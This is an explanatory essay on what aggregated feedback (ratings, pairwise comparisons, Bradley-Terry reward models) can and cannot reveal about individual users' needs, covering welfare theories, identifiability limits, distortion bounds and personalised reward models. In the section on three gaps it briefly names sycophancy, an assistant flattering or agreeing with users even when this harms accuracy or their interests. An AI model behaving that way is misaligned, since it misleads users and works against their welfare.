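# Whether AI Assistants Can Infer Individual Users' Needs from Aggregated Feedback

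## What assistants learn from feedback and what a user's need is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from aggregated feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons and usage records that a developer gathers from many people and combines to train or adjust one system. This feedback shows fairly directly which answers people tend to like, but it is much less clear that it can show what a particular user needs.

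Suppose two people each send an assistant this message, with no other details: "I can't stand my job any more. Should I quit?" One is a nurse whose night shifts are harming her health. She has a year's savings and an offer from a day clinic, and she has put the decision off for months. The other is a programmer who has two children and no savings, and has just had one very bad week. An answer that encouraged quitting would probably help the nurse but might leave the programmer unable to pay his rent.

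A user's need here means whatever would serve that user's welfare. It may differ from what the user clicks, approves of or asks for.

### From a click to a trained assistant

The most controlled kind of feedback is the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two responses to the same conversation and picks the better one. That person is often a paid annotator and not a user at all. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. The team filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model does not simply learn to like long replies. (Note the criterion. The developer chose "engaging", and a different developer could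 have asked for "useful" or "honest" and got different data from the same people.)

Feedback from users carries less information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not, so a contented user who never uses emojis counts the same as an annoyed one. They acknowledge this sort of limit and call the hearts practical proxies for satisfaction.

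Usage records also provide feedback by showing whether the user carried on within ten minutes, asked for the response again, or came back the next day. *WildReward* (2026) goes further and grades the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. An enthusiastic follow-up that builds on the answer gets a high grade. "Okay, next question" gets a neutral one, unless the grader adjusts the grade for the quality of the assistant's answer. The adjusted grade then partly reflects the grader's opinion as well as the user's feedback.

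All of this usually goes into a reward model, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as a neural network that maps an input and an output to a single score. The developer then trains the assistant against the scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in ChatGPT's training the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Han and colleagues combined three reward models, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7), one for safety (0.3) and one for hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three versions of the assistant). Their training process sampled four candidate responses at a time and used the best one for the update, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

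Developers can use a thumbs-up in different ways. It can be part of the reward, as in a 2025 update to ChatGPT. It can help select examples for further training, which Nie and colleagues settled on because they found raw user signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. It can also help evaluate a model before launch, as when OpenAI shows a candidate to a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch it. In each case the developer looks at totals across many people.

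### The Bradley-Terry formula

A comparison contains no number, only a choice, so something has to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. In the example of the message about quitting, response A advises finding another job first, response B advises handing in notice now, and 73 of 100 annotators choose A. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for B fit this almost exactly, since $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73. Scores of 11 and 10 would fit equally well, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each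 comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 when an annotator picks A and 1.31 when an annotator picks B.

The formula is based on a model of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that alignment researchers commonly assume "Boltzmann rationality", on which the probability of choosing an option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. $U$ is how much the person values the outcome, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick what they value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the option they value most. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with $r = \beta U$. So a score difference of 1 could mean a strong preference that people express unreliably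 or a mild one that they express reliably, and we can't tell which from the comparisons alone.

When one set of scores covers everybody, the 27 annotators' choices of B look like noise around a shared ranking. Those annotators may have been thinking of someone like the nurse, but the fitted scores don't show that.

In Meta's system, the reward model scores each candidate response using the system prompt, the character's instructions, the conversation history and the response itself. It has no separate input for the user. If the nurse and the programmer type the same words into a fresh conversation, the reward model ranks the possible answers identically for both. The wording they get may differ because assistants generate text with some randomness, but not because one of them has savings.

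### Principles and machine judgments

Human ratings are one of several signals. OpenAI lists whether users like the answer alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec (its written account of how its models should behave), but does not give the weights. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its models on a written constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so some of the comparisons come from a model applying principles.

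People still take part in training. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning. It adds that Anthropic may train on the chats of users who press a feedback button or otherwise allow it.

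Assistants can also learn from written principles, which makes it harder to infer from an assistant's behaviour what its feedback data taught it. An assistant might ask the nurse about her savings because it learned from a written principle, rather than from ratings, to attend to people's circumstances. Even if aggregated feedback cannot teach something, the assistant may have learned it elsewhere.

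### Choosing, saying and being better off

Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what a person does, and stated when the person reports it on being asked. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard problems with each. Inferring preferences from choices assumes that people calculate with unlimited time and knowledge. When people are asked for their preferences, they may answer dishonestly, and their answers can change with the phrasing of the question. Asking an assistant to regenerate a response is behaviour, so it counts as a revealed preference, while a thumbs-down is closer to a stated one. Pairwise comparisons are harder to classify because the annotator does choose, but between two texts, on request, and usually with nothing of their own at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues classify them as stated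 preferences.

A considered preference is different from both. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which argues for building recommender systems on language models, defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Its example is that many social media users strongly dislike the heated tone but still engage with posts that make it worse. Similarly, late on a bad evening the programmer may well reward the answer that tells him to walk out, then look at his bank statement the next morning and wish he had seen the other answer.

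Franklin and colleagues raise a good objection to treating considered preferences as the real ones and everything else as distortion: people may not want to be judged by what they prefer when they are calm, informed and have time to reflect. Some people feel that their true preferences come out when they are emotional. The nurse might say that her fury at four in the morning reflects what she wants better than the calm that has kept her in the job, and it's not clear what data could prove her wrong.

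Considered preference and welfare are also different concepts. Whether they coincide depends on what welfare is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* lays out philosophers' three main families of answers.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. On this view, the relevant evidence is how users feel, both during the chat and over the long run, and a click matters only as a hint of those feelings. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, all of them fake. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. An assistant that kept the programmer cheerful and unaware that a plan was failing would raise the same worry on a small scale, although a hedonist can answer that the programmer will suffer when the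 plan fails.

Desire theories hold that people are better off when they get what they want. This account fits feedback data best because economists, finding pleasure hard to measure and to compare between people, turned to preferences, which they thought choices could reveal. But the simple version has bad consequences. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that is free and harmless to obtain, gives no pleasure, and creates a powerful desire for more of itself every morning. The simple version implies that people who take it are better off, because they satisfy a strong desire every day, and a usage log would show only that they keep coming back.

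Defenders revise the theory by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and then by requiring that those desires be informed. For example, a man who has lived in a monastery since childhood may choose to stay only because he cannot picture anything else. Each revision makes clicks weaker evidence of what a user needs. Under the final version, what matters is what the user would want if they knew the facts, and few usage records contain that. Some people remain unconvinced even by this version, because a brilliant and fully informed mathematician might want above all to count blades of grass.

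According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people, and not just because they are pleasant or desired. Evidence of need then includes facts about how someone's life is going, and approval counts for less. Critics call these theories élitist because they seem to allow that something can benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit someone only if they also enjoy or want them.

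The accounts can disagree about ordinary cases. If the nurse takes a highly paid job many miles from her friends, a hedonist would ask how her days feel, a desire theorist would ask whether she wanted the job knowing what it involved, and an objective-list theorist might count the lost friendships against the move even if she hardly misses them. A thumbs-up on the answer that recommended the job would be some evidence under each account, but the strongest evidence only under the simplest form of the desire theory.

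In the meantime, developers need a working account of what users need. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing. The nurse's immediate desire is for an answer, her final goal may be to sleep at night, and the decision remains hers. The list doesn't pick a theory of welfare, but the document does use considered preference as a test at one point, treating reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

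### Three gaps

Between the pile of ratings and the nurse's need there are three separate inferences, and each can fail by itself.

The population-to-individual gap is the difference between what people in general prefer and what a particular user prefers. A 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that one reward model for everybody serves an "average user" who may not exist. This difficulty is called heterogeneity, meaning systematic differences between users' preferences as opposed to random noise in their answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as static as well as uniform, although a user's preferences may change within months.

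The feedback-to-welfare gap is the difference between what a person clicks, approves of or asks for and what would do that person good. It includes the inversion problem, the difficulty of inferring a person's mental state from their behaviour, and sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests.

The report-to-opinion gap is easier to overlook, because it concerns whether a rating expresses a view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to question the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method described above. People often answer questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They may also be answering different questions.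 One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Their disagreement about response A then shows the developer how they interpret the word, but very little about their views on jobs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially those between clearly good and clearly bad responses. They worry about value-laden judgments, which seem to include ratings of advice on leaving a job. Some people also misreport on purpose, to push the system in a direction they favour.

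Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this last question logically comes before the others, since there is no point in combining or personalising preferences that nobody holds. That seems right, but answering it would not settle the others. Even if every annotator had a firm opinion and reported it sincerely, the developer would have an accurate record only of what other people think about quitting, and some of those people would be wrong about what is good for them.

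If the programmer had his own reward model, trained on thousands of his ratings, his feedback would no longer be averaged with other people's. But the model would still learn what he rewards late on a bad evening, which may differ from what he needs. It would also learn from any ratings he gave without thinking.

The gap between feedback and welfare would be the hardest to close in practice. Suppose a developer closed it by tracing, a year later, everyone who had sent that message and measuring how their lives had gone by whichever account of welfare is correct. The developer might then know that the cautious answer works out better for most people who ask, but the nurse could still be one of the people for whom it doesn't.

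## What is lost when many users' comparisons are combined

Collecting more comparisons can correct some errors in a reward model. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the answer that advises finding another job first, the share in the whole population might be 65 or 80 per cent, and a million annotators would be enough to tell. But when each annotator answers once and anonymously, that share is all the developer learns about the two answers. Very different populations can produce the same share, and adding annotators from the same population won't show which kind it is.

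A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the kind collected would reveal it. Most research on this problem asks whether comparisons identify the response with the highest average utility across users. Some of it asks whether they identify what particular subgroups or individuals prefer, which takes more information. (Utility here means how strongly people prefer a response, so the gap between feedback and welfare stays open throughout.)

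### Indifference and division look the same

Suppose annotators split evenly between response A (find another job first) and response B (hand in notice now). This could happen because nobody has a preference and each person chooses at random. It could also happen because half the annotators choose A 90 per cent of the time and the other half choose B 90 per cent of the time, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

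If half of users choose response A over response B 90 per cent of the time and the other half do so 10 per cent of the time, their pooled choices split evenly, just as they would if no user had a preference. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal scores in both cases and fits the pooled data perfectly, but in the divided population its prediction of a 50 per cent chance of choosing A is wrong for every user. A good fit is therefore no evidence that users agree. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a good fit requires the odds that one response beats another to equal the ratio of two numbers, one for each response. Equal halves with opposite preferences can meet this condition as easily as a population with no preferences. When pooled data violate it, training finds the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation,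 and the pairs that annotators compared most often have the most influence on which approximation counts as nearest.

Comparing different pairs of answers may not help either. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that each person scores a response by adding up its features, such as relevance and style, using personal weights. If half the population had one set of weights and the other half had exactly the opposite weights, people would split evenly on every pair of responses.

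Asking each person twice helps distinguish the two populations, which asking even a million people once would not do. If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing A and the two answers are independent, they match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In the divided population, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for people in either half. If everyone is indifferent, it is 0.5. With a difference this large, fifty people answering twice would usually be enough to tell the populations apart.

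The second answer is less informative than the formula implies, because people remember their first answer. Someone with no preference who remembers answering A may answer A again to be consistent, and will then appear to have a firm preference.

### A mild majority can outvote a strong minority

Division also causes trouble when the developer cares only about the average user. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which most people slightly prefer one option and the rest strongly prefer the other. With 70 per cent preferring A by 1 unit and 30 per cent preferring B by 4 units, the figures are:

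| Group | Share of users | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 70% | +1 | 73% |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | −4 | 2% |
| Everyone combined | 100% | −0.5 | 52% |

A narrowly wins the pooled comparisons, so a single Bradley-Terry model would score it about 0.07 higher than B. But A's average utility is half a unit lower than B's, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

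The two disagree because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Increasing a person's preference from 0 to 1 unit raises their chance of choosing the better option by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 4 to 5 units raises it by only about one. Once the minority chooses B 98 per cent of the time, a stronger preference can barely change its choices. If its preference grew from 4 units to 400, A's share would drop from 51.7 to 51.2 per cent and A would still win. As Aouad and colleagues point out, the harm to the population as a whole therefore has no upper limit.

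Someone who believes in majority rule could say that A is the right choice. Calling it a mistake means adding up different people's utilities, but comparisons can't separate strong preferences from reliably expressed ones. The 30 per cent might simply answer more consistently than everyone else, rather than care more. The theoretical work mostly rules this out by assuming that everybody chooses with the same amount of noise, which nobody can check from single anonymous answers.

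Even if we accept average utility as the goal, win rates do not generally identify it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that win rates could identify average utility only if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in utility. If the relationship is nonlinear in any way, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities, even when only two responses are compared.

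In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for any continuous model of choice. In one argument, they take any population, multiply everyone's preferences by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. Average utility is unchanged, but 99 per cent of the comparisons are now coin tosses, so every win rate lies within half a percentage point of 50 per cent. Using 1,000 or 10,000 instead of 100 pushes the win rates even closer to 50 per cent, so no fixed number of anonymous comparisons can guarantee the right ranking.

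### How much average utility training can lose

Failing to find the best response would matter little if the response found were nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio that they call distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average utility that any permitted assistant could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the assistant that training produces}}$$

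The distortion figures describe the worst case over all possible populations, as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 2 means that in some population users get, on average, half of what they could have had. "Permitted" refers to the limit on how far training may move the assistant from its starting model.

The assumptions are fairly favorable to the developer. Each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same reliability $\beta$. At $\beta = 4$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 98 per cent of the time.

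Even so, if each user provides a single comparison, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion better than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many responses to choose from. At $\beta = 4$ this is about 2.07. The proof describes a population that hides its best response. Suppose about 2 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 98 per cent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. At $\beta = 4$ these numbers balance, and every response beats every other half of the time. The special response has about twice the average utility of the rest, but nothing in the comparisons marks it out. A developer can only guess, and with many responses the guess will nearly always miss.

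Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in this analysis it behaves exactly like standard training. Nash learning is an alternative method for finding an assistant whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted assistant.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
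|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Standard training and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The approximations hold for large β. Even if each user provides several comparisons, the lower bound of β/2 still applies to a broad class of methods that includes standard training and Nash learning.

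The exponential figure comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the assistant can give. Imagine three responses. Most users love response C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority cares only about B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. Both A and B usually lose to it, but B's few devoted supporters win it slightly more comparisons than A's mild popularity wins for A, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift stops it from learning to, training effectively chooses between A and B. It chooses B, which hardly anybody values. (So the loser from pooling isn't always a minority.)

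This example doesn't cover a common way to collect comparisons, which is to draw both responses from the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much distortion standard training can produce in that case, and know only that it can reach about β. The result that distortion can be unbounded also needs a special arrangement, in which the choice of one response in a pair depends on the choice of the other.

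Part of the loss comes from the voting rule that standard training implicitly follows. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores it can assign, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the chance that a random person prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule is the Borda count, and it tends to favour broadly acceptable responses.

Shirali and colleagues give an example of three equally large groups of users with different preferences for summary length. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second group reverses these values. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. Yet users prefer the medium summary to either alternative in 50.3 per cent of comparisons,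 so standard training ranks it highest.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another of their examples, raising the frequency of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. The same can happen with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four possible answers as competing responses and estimated each political group's utilities. The third answer had the highest Borda count, although the fourth had the highest average utility, and a modest change in the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner.

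### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues used a simulation to measure how large an ordinary reward model's error is, which is hard to judge from worst cases. They also tested a simple change to training that reduces the error.

They attribute the problem to standard training giving people unequal weight. If the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, training recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, and each user's weight is the average variance of that user's choices. Somebody who chooses response A over response B 73 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, while somebody who chooses A 2 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.02. People with strong preferences therefore count for less, and those whose choices never vary have no weight at all.

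The sign estimator replaces the usual logarithmic penalty with a count of the comparisons that the scores rank incorrectly, so only the sign of the score difference matters, not its size. It recovers the ranking by average utility if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under symmetry, the majority always chooses the response with the higher average utility. Common economic models of varied tastes, in which preferences follow a bell curve, satisfy this assumption.

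The 70/30 population isn't symmetric. Its average is −0.5, so the majority lies 1.5 units above the average and the minority 3.5 units below. Since 52 per cent of choices go to A, the sign estimator would also choose A. The estimator corrects the distorted weights when a population is symmetric, but it can't recover how strongly people feel, because the comparisons don't record that.

For the simulation, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", each consisting of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, they asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each twin would be to prefer one response over the other. They used these probabilities to calculate each twin's utilities and the true average across twins. Then they generated individual choices, trained on them, and checked how often the learned ranking disagreed with the average. Disagreement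 fell from 12 per cent of pairs with standard training to 8 per cent with the sign estimator. The angle between the learned and true average preferences, where 0 degrees would be a perfect match, fell from 63 to 41 degrees.

The simulated population was not symmetric, so the sign estimator seems to work despite some violation of its symmetry assumption. It also beat a more elaborate method that sorted users into two, three or five groups, even though that method used information about who had given which answer. But the twins' preferences are one model's estimates of what people prefer, and on average two twins differed by only about 10 percentage points. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew.

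The 8 per cent figure measures disagreement with the population average. In the divided population, an assistant could agree perfectly with that average and still be unable to predict which answer suits the nurse.

### What pooled data hide about subgroups

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that when subgroups disagree, pooled comparisons cannot identify both how large the subgroups are and what each one prefers, at any sample size. For example, an even split between options A and B might come from two equal groups, one choosing A 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. It might also come from 40 per cent of people choosing A 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent choosing it 30 per cent of the time. An analyst who reports either breakdown as a finding is relying on an assumption.

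The paper's simulations have two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes of a response. A reward model fitted to the pooled data learned weights close to zero, as if nobody cared about any of the attributes. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled data but about eight times larger, 0.06 to 0.07, within the subgroups. In a separate test, the ratio of subgroup error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups' preferences diverged. A developer who checks only the pooled error would therefore underestimate the subgroup errors most when the subgroups disagree most. The paper proposes that researchers report the make-up of their subgroups, the results within each one, the size of the identification gap, and how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture.

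An earlier impossibility result tried to say how badly a single reward model must serve each group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compare the parameters $\phi^*$ of the pooled reward model with the parameters $\phi_u^*$ that would fit group $u$ alone:

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2D}\sum_k \eta(k)\,\text{Diversity}(u,k)$$

Here $\eta(k)$ is group $k$'s share of the feedback, Diversity is the distance between two groups' choice probabilities, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the response features. With two groups, a minority that supplies 10 per cent of the feedback has a bound nine times as large as the majority's, because 90 per cent of the data comes from the other group.

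With three or more groups, however, the inequality can fail as stated. Suppose a third of users choose A 90 per cent of the time, a third choose it 10 per cent of the time, and a third are indifferent. The pooled model predicts 50 per cent, which matches the indifferent group exactly, although the inequality implies that the model must misrepresent them. So a single reward model can't match every group when groups disagree, but it may match one whose preferences happen to equal the average.

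### Data that would restore the information

Offering three responses instead of two is the cheapest remedy on paper. Suppose the divided population also sees response C, which advises taking a month's leave before deciding and which both halves place exactly midway between A and B. People in the half that favours A choose A, C and B in the proportions 9 to 3 to 1, and the other half reverses these. Combined, A gets about 38 per cent, C 23 per cent and B 38 per cent. An indifferent population would give each a third. The low figure for C reveals the division, even though every person has answered only once and every pair of responses would still have split evenly. (C might also do badly because everybody mildly dislikes it, but then it would lose its two-way comparisons too.)

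Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general. When users choose among at least three options, one answer from each of infinitely many users identifies the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary widely enough, and that the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails. It also assumes that people's preferences are independent of the prompts and responses they see. A developer can ensure this with paid annotators by assigning prompts at random. Independence is much less plausible for ordinary users, who write their own prompts. People who ask about night shifts probably have different preferences from people who ask about stock options.

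The gain from three-way questions was modest in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per user. With three-way questions, the models' accuracy rose from 52 and 55 per cent to 58 per cent for both opposed types, but fell slightly for the third, from 65 to 63 per cent. Models trained with the true types known reached 71 to 77 per cent. A choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, which may explain some of the improvement.

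The other well-studied remedy is to repeat the same comparison with the same person. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many repetitions it takes to rank language models by average utility. Let $p$ be a user's chance of choosing A. One answer per person reveals only the average of $p$ across users. A second answer also reveals how much $p$ varies, and each further answer adds another detail of its distribution. Average utility depends on the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so no finite number of these details can determine it exactly, but the approximation improves quickly with more answers per person.

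One of their estimators gives each person a value based on $W$, the number of times that person chose A in $d$ repetitions:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(H_W - H_{d-W}\right), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

In the 70/30 population (taking $\beta = 1$), averaging these values over very many people still puts A first when each person repeats the comparison four times. With five repetitions, the majority averages +0.93 and the minority −2.18, which puts B barely ahead. The estimate then has the right sign but is still far from the true gap of half a unit.

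In general, if $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer needs to detect, the number of repetitions must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and Aiyer and Shao prove that this many is also enough. Averaging the standard estimates of each person's utility can require repetitions in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that chooses the number of repetitions at random for each person and task. It needs many repetitions for a few people but only a constant number on average, between 1 and 2.24 in one of their simulations.

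These results assume that every user has the same known reliability and that repeated answers are independent, which may not hold if users remember their earlier answers. They also require users to repeat the same comparison on the same task, and developers rarely have such data. Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and those votes may not include any repeated comparisons.

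Less demanding information can still help. Shirali and colleagues pair each comparison with another by the same user, which lets them estimate how much users vary and partly correct the training objective. The developer needs only a random label linking the two answers, not the user's name. Response times may also help, since Halpern and colleagues note that how long a person takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

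A three-way question could reveal that half of the population favours A, but not whether the nurse does. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one person's comparisons can identify that person's weights if they include at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as there are weights. The simulation with digital twins used 2,880 weights per person, so the nurse would have to make at least 2,880 different comparisons. She would also have to repeat each one many times, because the calculation uses her probability of choosing a response rather than a single choice.

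The task is far easier if the developer already knows how the population divides. If the developer knows that half of people choose B 90 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 10 per cent of the time, a single choice of B by the nurse raises the probability that she belongs to the first half from 50 to 90 per cent. A second choice of B, if independent of the first, raises it to about 99 per cent.

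## How personalised reward models estimate one user from many

Developers rarely know in advance how the population divides. If they did, they could place the nurse in the right half after two or three choices. A personalised reward model, whose scores depend on which user is asking, is meant to learn from the same data both how users differ and where each one fits. Training it requires records that show which comparisons came from the same person.

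### Shared directions and personal weights

Later researchers often compare their methods with the one that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call low-rank reward modelling. It starts by turning each response into a vector, a list of numbers that an existing reward model computes as it reads the prompt and the response. In their experiments the list has 4,096 numbers. Training then finds a few directions in the space of these vectors, and each direction gives every response a score on some quality. All users share the directions. What belongs to the individual user is a weight on each direction, and the reward is the weighted sum:

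$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the vector for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the columns of $V$ are the $K$ shared directions, and $w_u$ holds user $u$'s $K$ weights.

Suppose the two directions are brevity and warmth. Two replies to the message about quitting both advise finding another job first, but one is short and blunt and the other long and sympathetic. The short reply scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and the long reply scores 1 and 3. For a user with weights of 0.9 on brevity and 0.1 on warmth, the rewards are 2.8 and 1.2, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 83 per cent chance that this user will pick the short reply. For a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the rewards are 1.5 and 2.5, and the chance falls to 27 per cent.

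Training adjusts the directions and every user's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the directions and fits only that person's weights. If the nurse compares three pairs like this one and picks the warm reply twice, her best-fitting weights are about 0.33 for brevity and 0.67 for warmth, because these give the warm reply a two-thirds chance of being picked. If she had compared only one pair and picked the warm reply, the best fit would have been 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth, as if brevity didn't matter to her.

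With eight shared directions learned from other people's comparisons, the nurse needs only eight weights instead of 4,096. Recommender systems have long used this idea to fill in a huge table of users and items from a few entries per user. An assistant can produce far too many different responses for such a table, so the directions apply to vectors that represent the responses.

Which users a model can represent depends partly on the weights it allows. Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so it can represent a user who dislikes warmth only if another direction measures coldness. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. On simulated users with opposed tastes, its method predicted 89 per cent of choices with a single direction. LoRe predicted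 51 per cent, about the same as guessing, and needed a second direction to reach similar accuracy.

Once weights can take any value, the analyst chooses labels such as "brevity" and "warmth". Replacing the two directions with their sum and difference, and adjusting every user's weights to match, would give exactly the same predictions. The comparisons can therefore identify each user's rewards, but not which qualities users have in mind.

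### Embeddings, ideal points and uncertainty

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents P-RLHF, a method that does not need a separate reward model. It learns an embedding for each user, a short series of vectors placed before the prompt as if they were extra words. It trains the assistant and the embeddings together on the comparisons. In one design, each user's embedding is a shared component plus a personal offset. New users get only the shared component, so the nurse would at first receive answers fitted to what users have in common.

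PAL, a method by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, gives each user an ideal point. In one version, as Bose and colleagues describe it, this point is a weighted mixture of a few prototypes, and a response's reward depends on its distance from the point. With LoRe's weights, a user who likes warmth always likes more of it, but an ideal point can represent someone who wants only a moderate amount. If the nurse's ideal is 2 on the warmth scale, replies at 1 and 3 suit her equally well.

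LoRe and PAL each produce a single best estimate per user, without showing whether it rests on three comparisons or three hundred. Probabilistic versions also track how uncertain the estimate is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a bell curve over possible preferences. Each comparison contributes its own bell curve, and the method multiplies these together, so the more certain ones have more influence and the result narrows as comparisons accumulate. The user's weights then depend on how close the combined curve is to each of several shared curves.

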